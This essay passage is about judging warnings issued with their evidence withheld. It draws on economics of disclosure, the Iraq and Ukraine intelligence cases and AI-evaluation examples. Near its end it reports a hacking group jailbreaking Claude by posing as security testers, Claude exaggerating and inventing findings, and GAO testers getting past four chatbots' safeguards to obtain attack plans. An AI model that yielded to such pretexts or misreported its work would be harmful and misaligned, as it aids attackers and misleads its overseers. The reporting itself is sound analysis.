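The 10% suspicion came from a guess about the nonprofit's motives. Economists call communication cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker with known motives can then convey only rough categories, which can be finer when the two sides want more similar things.

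Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The regulator wants its response to match the danger, and the nonprofit always wants a response 10 points stronger. If the regulator believed exact figures, a nonprofit that found a danger level of 50 would report 60. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the nonprofit would then add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

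A rough statement can still be credible. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the equation for the boundaries between categories, and with these numbers it yields two categories, "below 30" and "above 30." The regulator assumes the middle of whichever range it hears, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30." A nonprofit that found exactly 30 would want a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it is indifferent between the two statements. If it found less than 30, it prefers to say "below 30," and if it found more, it prefers to say "above 30," so it tells the truth either way. If the two sides differed by only 2 points, five categories would work. If they differed by 25 points or more, no division into categories would work.

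An evaluator that wants every model banned is in an even worse position, because the regulator learns nothing from its call for a ban, but it can sometimes convey a comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller can't credibly call both excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an evaluator that opposes all releases might be believable about which of two models is worse, or whether a model is more dangerous in biology or in hacking. The result requires the seller to be indifferent about which good the buyer takes, and Wolitzky doubts that it holds if the seller even slightly prefers one. A grudge against one of the developers would likewise undermine the credibility of the evaluator's comparison.

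### How to read the missing evidence

The nonprofit could publish its questions but has decided not to, and a skeptic may hold that against it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the skeptic's reasoning with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may withhold information but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six," customers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If there is no label, they assume that the box is empty, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

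In what economists call unraveling, silence becomes a worse sign at each step. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that everyone else averages 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by revealing. The students who remain silent now average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal their grades too, and so on down to the student with the lowest average.

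The unraveling argument, that the nonprofit would show its questions if they were strong, does not justify the regulator in treating hidden questions as worthless. The argument requires that the nonprofit lose nothing by showing its evidence and that the regulator can tell when it is withholding something, a condition that Milgrom spells out. A secret test does not meet the first requirement.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analyzed disclosure with a known cost. According to Smith's lecture, at the cutoff between showing and hiding evidence, the value of the evidence minus the cost of showing it equals the average value of all the evidence that stays hidden. Suppose the strength of an evaluator's evidence is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100.

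| Cost of disclosure, in the same points | Evaluators hide evidence weaker than | Average strength of hidden evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody hides anything | 0, if someone did |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone hides it | 50 |

As the cost rises, evaluators with good evidence also start to hide it, so hiding it becomes a weaker sign that the evidence is bad. At a cost of 50, hiding the evidence is no sign at all, because the regulator would have assumed 50 before hearing anything.

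This helps the nonprofit only if the regulator believes that the cost is real, and an evaluator with weak evidence can also claim that its method is sensitive. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study a cost that the sender knows and the audience can only guess. They tested the idea on company managers' earnings forecasts. Managers published a good deal of bad news, which the classical theory with a fixed cost rules out, and the estimated costs were high on average but varied widely. If the costs of AI evaluators vary as much, a regulator should ask about each withheld item separately rather than accept a general claim of sensitivity. The nonprofit can say exactly who would exploit its 100 questions and how. If it also withheld the scores of human experts, it could name no such harm, and the regulator would be right to suspect that those scores were unfavorable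 to its case.

Partial disclosure invites a similar suspicion. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only a few of many facts, the salesman picks the most favorable ones. The buyer should therefore assume that every other fact is no better than the weakest one shown. If the nonprofit chooses which three sample questions to publish, a careful biologist will assume that they are the best three. Drawing the questions at random, by a process the nonprofit doesn't control, would avoid this.

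Silence is harder to interpret when outsiders don't know whether there was anything to disclose. Smith's lecture attributes this point to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose a developer publishes no results from a biology test, and the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer never ran one. On a scale where 100 is the most reassuring result, the regulator should treat the silence as about 41, rather than the 0 that full unraveling would imply, because it can't tell developers with bad results from those with none. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) observes that unraveling is often incomplete in real markets, and this may be part of the reason. The paper adds that AI developers can also be selective about which benchmark results they publish.

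### Giving the evaluator something to lose

In cheap talk models, lying carries no penalty, while in unraveling models it is impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. Most evaluators are somewhere in between, because they could lie but would face a penalty if anyone found out. They can also deliberately increase that penalty. Economists call such an action a costly signal, and it persuades people when it hurts a liar more than an honest speaker.

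Warranties are one example. Grossman describes a model by the economist Michael Spence in which makers of good products signal quality by offering larger warranties than makers of bad ones. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. Promising to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car much more than the maker of a good one, so buyers can rely on the promise without understanding engines.

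The nonprofit could offer something similar by depositing $100,000 and forfeiting it if an agreed panel later finds the model harmless. If it warned because of its test result, it has a 49% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of $49,000. An evaluator that warned regardless of its test result would have a 95% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of $95,000. If being believed is worth between $49,000 and $95,000 to each of them, the deposit would therefore deter the second evaluator but not the first.

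That range is narrow, and a wealthy or fanatical evaluator would pay far more than $95,000 to stop a release. An evaluator would also lose the deposit for an honest warning that turned out to be wrong. A regulator can be right to order a delay when the probability of danger is 24%, but the model will be harmless in about three out of four such cases, so a small nonprofit would keep quiet. It would be better to make the return of the deposit depend on facts the evaluator controls, such as whether it set the bar of 70 in advance and whether the model scored 83.

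An evaluator that accuses a developer also risks losing access to the developer's models, so an evaluator that takes this risk is probably serious. A campaign group that never tests models has no such access to lose. The risk is only weak evidence that the test was accurate, because an honest evaluator with a bad test takes the same risk. Dependence on access also makes the evaluator's reassurances less believable, because it gives the evaluator a reason not to accuse the developer.

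An evaluator puts its reputation at stake with a warning only if it expects to issue more warnings later, so one that is about to run out of funding has little to lose by being wrong.

At most, these signals can remove doubt about the evaluator's motives, which in the example raises the probability from 24% back to 51%. Raising it further requires evidence about the detection method.

### What to ask when the evidence is hidden

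The regulator should first ask how many harmless models the evaluator has run through the test, how many of those the test flagged, and who decided they were harmless. The false alarm rate matters more than a list of dangerous models the test caught, so an evaluator should not offer only the list. A blinded trial can measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate without exposing the test.

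Knowing who pays an evaluator helps the regulator judge the evaluator's incentives, but it is more useful to ask whether the evaluator would want the same outcome if the model were harmless. If so, the regulator should give little weight to the evaluator's call for a ban and more to its comparisons between models.

The most useful evidence in an evaluator's record is a model that it tested and did not warn about. An evaluator that warns whatever it finds would have no such case, so even one greatly reduces the suspicion that the evaluator does this. Correct warnings don't reduce that suspicion, because an evaluator that always warns would have issued them too. If the suspicion starts at 10%, a warning that proves correct raises it to about 12%, while one that proves wrong raises it to about 74%.

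The regulator should also ask, preferably before the test, what the evaluator would say if it found nothing. If the evaluator would say nothing, the regulator needs to know how many other tests it ran. Suppose the nonprofit tested the model for ten different dangers, each time with a 4% false-alarm rate, and announced only the alarm. A harmless model would set off at least one of the ten tests about a third of the time. If the prior is still 5%, and a dangerous model is dangerous in only one of the ten ways, the warning would raise the probability of danger to just 12%, even if the nonprofit were honest about the test it chose to report.

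## How audiences have received warnings with the evidence withheld

Most audiences judge an unexplained warning by what they remember of the issuer, what they already think likely, and what they would have to give up to act on it. A regulator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to believe the warning, but few audiences do.

Three warnings give some idea of how audiences respond when evidence is withheld. In 2003 the US government tried to persuade the United Nations that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. In each case, the issuers published some evidence but withheld what skeptics most wanted to see.

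| | Iraq, 2003 | Ukraine, 2021–22 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program | Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion | AI did 80–90% of the hackers' work |
| Shown | Satellite images, intercepted calls, drawings | Satellite images, summaries of Russian plans | An account of the attacks, with rough timings |
| Withheld | The human sources and the doubts about them | Intercepts and any human sources | Technical traces, prompts, names of tools, some evidence of the link to China |
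| Who believed it | Much of the American press, but not France, Russia or China | Britain and the Baltic states early, Poland late, France and Germany hardly at all | Some policymakers, but few of the security specialists who commented in public |
| What proved true | Almost none of the claims about weapons | The invasion, but not the predicted dates or the quick Russian victory | AI agents can carry out attacks, but outsiders can't check the percentage |

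### Iraq, 2003

Near the start of his speech on Iraq to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said, "I cannot tell you everything that we know" (PBS NewsHour, *Powell Presents Evidence to U.N. in the Case Against Iraq*, 2003). He showed the Council satellite images and transcripts of intercepted phone calls, and asked it to trust him on the rest. He assured the Council that it was hearing "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence" (ReliefWeb, *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm*). George Tenet, the head of the CIA, sat behind Powell (Dylan and Maguire, *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, 2022), so the agency was visibly staking its reputation on the speech.

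Powell's most vivid claim was that Iraq had built biological weapons factories on trucks and railway cars. He had no photographs of them and showed drawings instead. The main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had defected to Germany. German intelligence officers passed on reports of their interviews but did not let the CIA question Curveball before the war. By early 2003, officers in both countries doubted the story, though Powell later said nobody had told him of those doubts. The Council had to trust Powell, who trusted the CIA, which was relying on interviews it had not conducted. In 2011 Curveball admitted to The Guardian that he had made the story up.

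Powell cited three other sources for the mobile factories, which made the claim look well supported. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of these sources a fabricator, yet his information stayed in use. When sources are withheld, the audience can't tell how many are sound.

The public also missed some of the agencies' own doubts. In October 2002 the agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in 2004 and found that the public version had left out the names of the agencies that disagreed. It had also dropped many phrases such as "we judge," so opinions read as facts. The Energy Department, which employed the government's experts on centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium), thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for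 its nuclear program. Readers of the public version learned only that "some" specialists thought so.

Secrecy did not require either change. Keeping the words "we judge" would not have exposed a source, and Iraq would have learned very little from seeing the Energy Department named. But when outsiders know that an issuer is withholding details for good reason, they cannot tell whether it has also removed details that weaken its case. The public could not read even a redacted version of the estimate until the war was under way.

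Powell's speech did well at home, where the Washington Post headed its editorial "Irrefutable," but in the Security Council, China, Russia and France still called for a political settlement (RFE/RL, 2003). The arms-control analyst Joseph Cirincione offered a reason on the day of the speech, in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* (2003). He thought Powell had shown that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors, but that most nations had heard no new evidence of a danger urgent enough to justify an invasion. On this account, other governments could accept everything Powell showed them and still reject his conclusion, so the hidden evidence was not the main difficulty. Similarly, a biologist could accept the nonprofit's score of 83 and deny that it indicates danger.

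US-led forces invaded in March 2003 and never found the weapons. The presidential commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments." The governments that held out were right to do so, although several of them had also suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons and had doubted the urgency of the threat more than the factual claims.

### Ukraine, 2021–22

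In mid-November 2021, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, told a meeting of NATO intelligence chiefs that there was a real chance of a massive Russian invasion of Ukraine. Most of them were skeptical, according to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders. President Biden then ordered officials to share as much intelligence as possible with allies and to declassify some of it for the public. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* cites experts who said governments had never released intelligence so extensively or so close to real time.

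Even so, the public saw little of the underlying material. There were some satellite images and confidential briefings for trusted journalists, but Dylan and Maguire classify most of the releases as "intelligence-led communications," which state findings without providing the reports behind them.

On February 3, 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price announced that Russia was considering making a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, showing corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invading. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the evidence. Price replied that the evidence was declassified intelligence. When Lee asked where it was, Price said "I just delivered it" and offered a printout of his own statement. According to the transcript in the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022), Lee objected that this was only Price "saying it" and brought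 up the weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

Price gave two reasons for withholding the evidence. One was to protect sources and methods. The other was that the announcement was meant to deter Russia, so the absence of a video would not show that Russia had never planned one. Lee answered that this made the claim unprovable.

A warning can prevent the event it predicts, so the absence of the event does not prove the warning wrong. But an issuer who can always say this will never have to admit a mistake. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, asks who should bear the burden of proof in such cases but does not settle the question. Dylan and Maguire give an example from 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it expected an Iraqi attack. The attack never came, so the assessment looked wrong even though it may have been right.

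An AI evaluator can partly avoid this problem, because even after the developer fixes the model, somebody with a copy of the old version can repeat the test.

#### Why allies doubted the warning

Many European officials attributed their doubts to Iraq. One foreign minister told the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, "I'm old enough to remember 2003," and added that he had believed the Americans then. The minister said the allies had received real warnings but were told to "take our word for it," because the most sensitive material often came with its origin obscured. John Foreman, then Britain's defense attaché in Moscow, also called the distrust a legacy of Iraq.

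Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, disagreed. He told the same reporters that the evidence was overwhelming and that nothing withheld would have changed the allies' minds, because they were convinced an invasion made no sense.

Sullivan had an interest in saying so, but others support much of his account. Etienne de Poncins, then France's ambassador to Ukraine, said the French had the same information about the troops but differed over "what was in Putin's head." European services thought the Russian force far too small. A Western service had obtained Moscow's own estimate that 10% of Ukrainians, about four million people, would fight. Polish intelligence saw poorly trained and supplied recruits in Belarus and took them for a diversion. A British official said the doubters began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British began by asking why he wouldn't.

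The strongest evidence for Sullivan's view comes from Kyiv. In February 2022 Ukrainian border guards intercepted a message from the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus, reporting that his men would soon be in the capital. A well-informed source told the reporters that President Zelenskiy heard the recording but remained unconvinced. His own side had collected this raw evidence, so neither American secrecy nor memories of Iraq can explain his doubt.

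Zelenskiy also stood to lose a great deal by acting on the warning. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports estimates that the invasion scare cost Ukraine more than $15 billion, and Zelenskiy feared that panic would empty the country before Russia invaded. A leader in that position needs to be more confident in a warning than a foreign ally does before acting on it, and may publicly call it false when he only thinks it uncertain. Zelenskiy was also hearing the opposite of the warning from France and Germany.

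Most governments that believed the warning had their own evidence. Britain had its own intelligence channels. Estonia's foreign intelligence service assessed that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. Poland changed its mind in the last two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus. But French military intelligence had also followed the buildup closely, and according to Gustafson and colleagues, it accepted the warning only on the evening before the attack.

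#### What the warning got right

Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, and attacked Kyiv, as the Americans and British had said it would. They had earlier suggested at least two wrong dates, January 20 and February 16. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, later remarked that they had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. Each missed date could reasonably count against the warning, but only weakly, because an army that is ready to attack can wait.

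US and British agencies made a bigger mistake in expecting Kyiv to fall within days or weeks. The skeptical European services were closer to the truth on this point. One European official told the *Taipei Times* reporters that his service had thought Russia's invasion plan was "completely insane."

This mistake affected how the Americans acted on their own warning. In November 2021 Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's new defense minister, asked for more and better weapons at the Pentagon and was firmly refused. He compared his country to a neighbor with three days to live, to whom people offer pity but not expensive medicine. (Britain did send anti-tank weapons before the invasion, and Gustafson and colleagues credit the intelligence with strengthening the case for them.) An audience should therefore judge the parts of a warning separately. A regulator might have good reason to accept the nonprofit's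 finding that a model can help with a biological weapon, but much less reason to accept its forecast of the death toll.

The releases failed to deter Russia, though Price had named deterrence as one of their purposes. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that governments should never count on public intelligence to stop an attack. The releases may have done more to shape the allies' response. Dylan and Maguire point out that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, went from seeking a "new start" with Moscow in December to threatening "serious consequences" in mid-February, by which time releases were almost daily. Marleku (2025), in *Public intelligence as a strategic tool*, also finds that they strengthened unity among Western allies. But the troops were gathering throughout those weeks, and the invasion itself then united the allies, so nobody has a way to separate the effect of the releases from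 that of the events. Harrington, writing in the first week of the war, warned against assuming that the releases had been decisive.

Being right restored much of the reputation the agencies had lost over Iraq. Officials then began to use that credibility to support weaker claims. Gustafson and colleagues quote one saying of later releases, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it." They argue that the agencies will lose the trust they have just regained if this continues.

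### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a hacking group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts over the next ten days and notified victims and authorities. It urged security teams to assume that "a fundamental change has occurred."

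The claim that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work drew the most attention. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than any person could type them. It did not publish the calculation, but it gave timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was at most about 14%, which fits the claim.

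However, this leaves out the software framework that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built it and that this was the hardest part. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that, according to Klein, a human also reviewed Claude's list of possible targets before Claude probed them. The percentage therefore depends on what counts as work. Klein described a tool that let skilled people do much more, but a reader of the headline figure might picture hackers who just pressed a button.

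#### What the specialists missed

Security companies that report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers and the digital fingerprints of their tools. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organizations search their own systems for these traces to check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic published no indicators for the attacks it reported and didn't name the hacking tools, though it said most were freely available.

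Many specialists harshly criticized the report. The Stack quotes one consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value" and another specialist who complained that readers could verify very little of it. The Stack contrasts it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, also about suspected Chinese hackers who used language models. Volexity admitted that no single piece of evidence proved the use of AI, but its report included indicators that others could check.

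Others attacked the substance of the warning. Security researcher Dan Tentler said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that he refused to believe attackers could make models do things nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the hackers had invented nothing new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

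Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, was more measured. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had to step in. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

#### Anthropic's replies

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. He gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's security ministry. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

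Private sharing partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic left defenders without help, at least for the recipients. It doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe the report unless some recipients say publicly what they found.

Anthropic had a better case for withholding some of this material than the rest. Other attackers could have copied the deceptive prompts used to jailbreak Claude. But publishing the addresses of the hackers' computers would probably have taught the hackers little, because they already knew from their closed accounts that Anthropic had caught them. If some indicators would have identified victims or shown how Anthropic tracks such groups, the company could have said so and published the others.

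Anthropic disclosed in the report that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have stolen passwords that didn't work. This was embarrassing for a company that sells Claude, and it weakened the claim of a fundamental change. The disclosure should have made the report more credible, because an issuer that only wanted to impress or frighten people would have had reason to leave it out.

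The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 weakened the broadest doubts by showing that AI agents can carry out much of a break-in themselves. It did not establish what share of the work Claude did in September 2025. A company would have been right to distrust the percentage in the warning, but if it ignored the warning for that reason, it would have been unprepared for such an attack.

### Experiments on secrecy and belief

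Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust information more because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on this effect. The 2013 press article *how secrecy can distort data* gives many of the details.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser. They read one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each of four foreign politicians and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the United States should support each one. The average rating was 2.53 among participants told that the unfavorable facts had been secret and the favorable ones public, and 3.01 among those told the reverse.

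In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, which advises the president. Each student saw one of the papers with a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Students rated the Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 for quality when it had the stamp and 6.89 when it didn't. In the third experiment, people again rated a Security Council document more highly when they thought it was secret, and they judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions were based on secret information.

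*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that ratings in the second experiment averaged 7.46 across both papers with the stamp and 6.93 without. If equal numbers of students saw each version, the State Department's paper must have scored about 6.9 with the stamp and 7.0 without, so the whole effect came from the other paper. With 56 students, this difference between the papers could be chance. It could also mean that secrecy impresses people only when they expect the issuer to have valuable secrets, in which case a small nonprofit would gain little from it.

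Unlike the nonprofit's readers, these participants could read the secret material, and the stamp only showed where it had been. Matt Lee, by contrast, could not read the material he was asking for. The experiments also had no opponent claiming that the document was wrong or its author biased.

The psychologists wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of information simply because it is secret. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, objected that this is an error only if secret information is no more accurate than public information, which the experiments did not test. The objection is fair, since governments spend a lot of money to learn things that newspapers can't. But an AI evaluator has no track record for readers to rely on, so they have less reason to assume that its secret information is accurate.

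*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studied a related kind of secrecy, in which officials withhold their names. In its two nationally representative surveys, people supported a government's covert action more after a message from unnamed officials than after one from named officials. The author suggests that readers took the unattributed message as a sign that the action had succeeded. This is some evidence against the common assumption that anonymity always makes a message less believable, though the message was reassuring rather than a warning.

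*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes an experiment in which people generally disliked secret talks, but objected less when the government was protecting sensitive information and more when it wanted to avoid criticism at home. The experiment tested reactions to talks, not warnings, but the result suggests that the nonprofit should give its reason for secrecy at once, because a developer that disputes the finding will readily suggest a worse reason.

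### Why specialists and other readers may react in opposite ways

In these experiments ordinary readers often gave extra weight to secret information, whereas many of the specialists who read Anthropic's report trusted it less because of its secrecy. This is probably partly because specialists know what is missing. Someone who has never heard of an indicator of compromise won't notice that a report has none, but a specialist who has read hundreds of such reports notices at once, and also knows that other companies publish indicators without much harm. Withholding them therefore looks like a choice to the specialist, and the unraveling argument applies with some force.

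Specialists also want to use the evidence. Beaumont complained partly that the report contained no "actionable intelligence," which would be a fair criticism even if everything in the report were true. Counting hostile comments therefore overstates how many specialists thought Anthropic was wrong. The specialists who comment in public are not a random sample of the profession, and none of the experiments compared specialists with anyone else, so the two groups may differ less than they appear to.

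Experience can mislead specialists too. Tentler judged what hackers could get from a model by what he and his colleagues got from it. Europe's intelligence services judged Putin by what a sensible planner would do. Huw Dylan, the historian who wrote with Maguire, told the *Taipei Times* reporters that analysts have long been unwilling to predict a dramatic break with the past, and that an analyst who predicts something momentous has "more to answer for" if it doesn't happen. An AI expert who publicly endorses a warning takes the same risk.

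So specialists' doubts are stronger evidence when they concern the specialists' own field. The Energy Department's experts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes, which were within their expertise. The European services were also within theirs when they judged correctly that Russia's force was too small to hold Ukraine, but they were wrong to conclude that Putin would therefore not send it. If a biologist tells the regulator that questions like the nonprofit's three published samples miss the hardest step in making a weapon, the regulator should take that very seriously. If the same biologist says that no language model could help with such work, the regulator should ask how recently he has tried one, because that claim depends on knowing what current models can do.

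## Writing versions for the developer, the regulator and the public

The nonprofit's three audiences need different things from its warning, and each could misuse different parts of it. A single text would reveal too much to the developer or too little to the regulator. Intelligence services have long written several versions of the same finding, and courts have rules for deciding when a summary can replace a secret document.

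### Tear lines

A tear line is a mark on a secret report. The text above it is for readers with clearance to see everything. The text below it gives the substance to a wider readership without identifying the source or the method, and on a paper copy a reader could tear off that part and pass it on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209) generally requires them to issue reports about threats with a tear line.

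Its central rule is that the facts and judgments below the line must be consistent with the original report. The directive also lists what an agency may leave out, such as details that identify a source, information about covert action, and material that a foreign government supplied with restrictions. Doubts and disagreements are not on the list. An agency can therefore hide a source's name but has no general license to hide the source's unreliability. When it passes on raw threat information about a target in the United States, it must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined" and add whatever context it safely can. If it later changes its mind about a source, it must tell the people who received the tear line. (The directive exempts National Intelligence Estimates, the type of document that lost its caveats over Iraq, from the duty to carry a tear line.)

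A recipient who needs more detail can ask for it. The agency normally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The recipient must say who will read the text and why, and may propose wording, subject to the agency's approval. An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the recipient can appeal. This procedure would suit an AI evaluator, because the recipient knows what it needs to say and the evaluator knows what would reveal the method. A developer's safety team might ask whether it can tell its board that the problem lies in laboratory work rather than general biology.

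Nobody below the line can check whether the consistency rule was followed. The rule also permits some misleading omissions. "The model scored 83" would be consistent with a full report in which the same model scored 20 on a second test. The nonprofit needs a stricter rule that keeps any fact that would make a reader believe the warning less in every version, in vaguer words if necessary. ODNI's companion directive, ICD 208, suggests how to do that by calling for guidance on describing sources at several levels of secrecy. The nonprofit could describe the people who wrote the questions without naming them, as "nine biologists, none of whom works for a competitor."

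### Words for likelihood and confidence

People assign very different probabilities to words such as "likely," and tend to assume that others read them the same way. A hedge can therefore mislead readers even if every editor leaves it unchanged. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, gives American analysts two sets of terms with fixed probability ranges and discourages them from mixing the sets.

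| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The nonprofit estimates 51%, a "roughly even chance," while the regulator, which doubts the nonprofit's motives, estimates 24%. The standard word for 24% is "unlikely," and an official who hears that word may well do nothing, even though a month's delay was worth ordering at any probability above 10%. The nonprofit should print the number next to the word.

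A confidence level describes how good the grounds for a judgment are, not how likely the event is. The directive gives no numbers for confidence levels, and it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack."

Suppose the nonprofit's false-alarm rate of 4% comes from a trial on 50 harmless models, two of which the test flagged. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The probability that the flagged model is dangerous would be about 80% at the low end of that range and about 25% at the high end. So the model has a roughly even chance of being dangerous, and confidence in that estimate is moderate at best. The directive also asks analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what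 would change it. In this case, a trial on more harmless models would.

### Substitutes in court

American prosecutors face a similar problem when a defendant has a right to secret evidence. Before 1980, a defendant could threaten to reveal secrets at trial and hope that the government would drop the case. The Classified Information Procedures Act of that year lets the government ask the judge to accept a substitute for a secret document, either a summary or a statement admitting the fact that the document would tend to prove. At trial, the judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense as the document would. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge will ordinarily dismiss the charges, but may instead impose a lesser penalty such as striking a witness's testimony.

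The case of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member charged over the attacks of September 11, 2001, tested the idea. Moussaoui wanted testimony from captured al-Qaeda leaders, but the government would not produce them. An appeals court borrowed the Act's approach and ordered written substitutes based on summaries of what the prisoners had told their interrogators. The court let the defense pick passages first, and the government could then object or argue for additions.

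In the nonprofit's case, the developer is in the defendant's position. To test a draft, the nonprofit could list the objections a competent developer would raise and check whether the draft gives the developer enough detail to raise them. For example, the developer might object that the model looked up the answers on the web, that the answers are in standard textbooks, or that the test bypassed filters that will be in place at release.

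Admitting a fact is particularly useful here because it can settle an objection without revealing any test questions. Suppose 30 of the 100 answers are in standard textbooks. The nonprofit can say so, and add that the model got 28 of those right and 55 of the other 70. This admission weakens the evidence, because on those 70 questions alone the model scored 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 87%, and the lower end is below the 70% threshold. But a biologist would have raised the point anyway, and the nonprofit looks better for having raised it first.

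However, the nonprofit has no judge. In court, a neutral judge reads both the document and the substitute, and the government loses something if the substitute is inadequate.

### The GAO's chatbot tests

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, issued a warning about AI with much of its evidence removed. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. Two chatbots produced plans for mass-casualty bombings, and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators bypassed them every time.

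The GAO report names the four platforms but gives the results under the letters A to D, which GAO assigned at random. For each letter, a table shows the type of attack, whether the platform suggested a place and a time, whether the plan was workable, and how the platform resisted. The report leaves out the prompts and technical details of the attacks. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, gave safety as the reason, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

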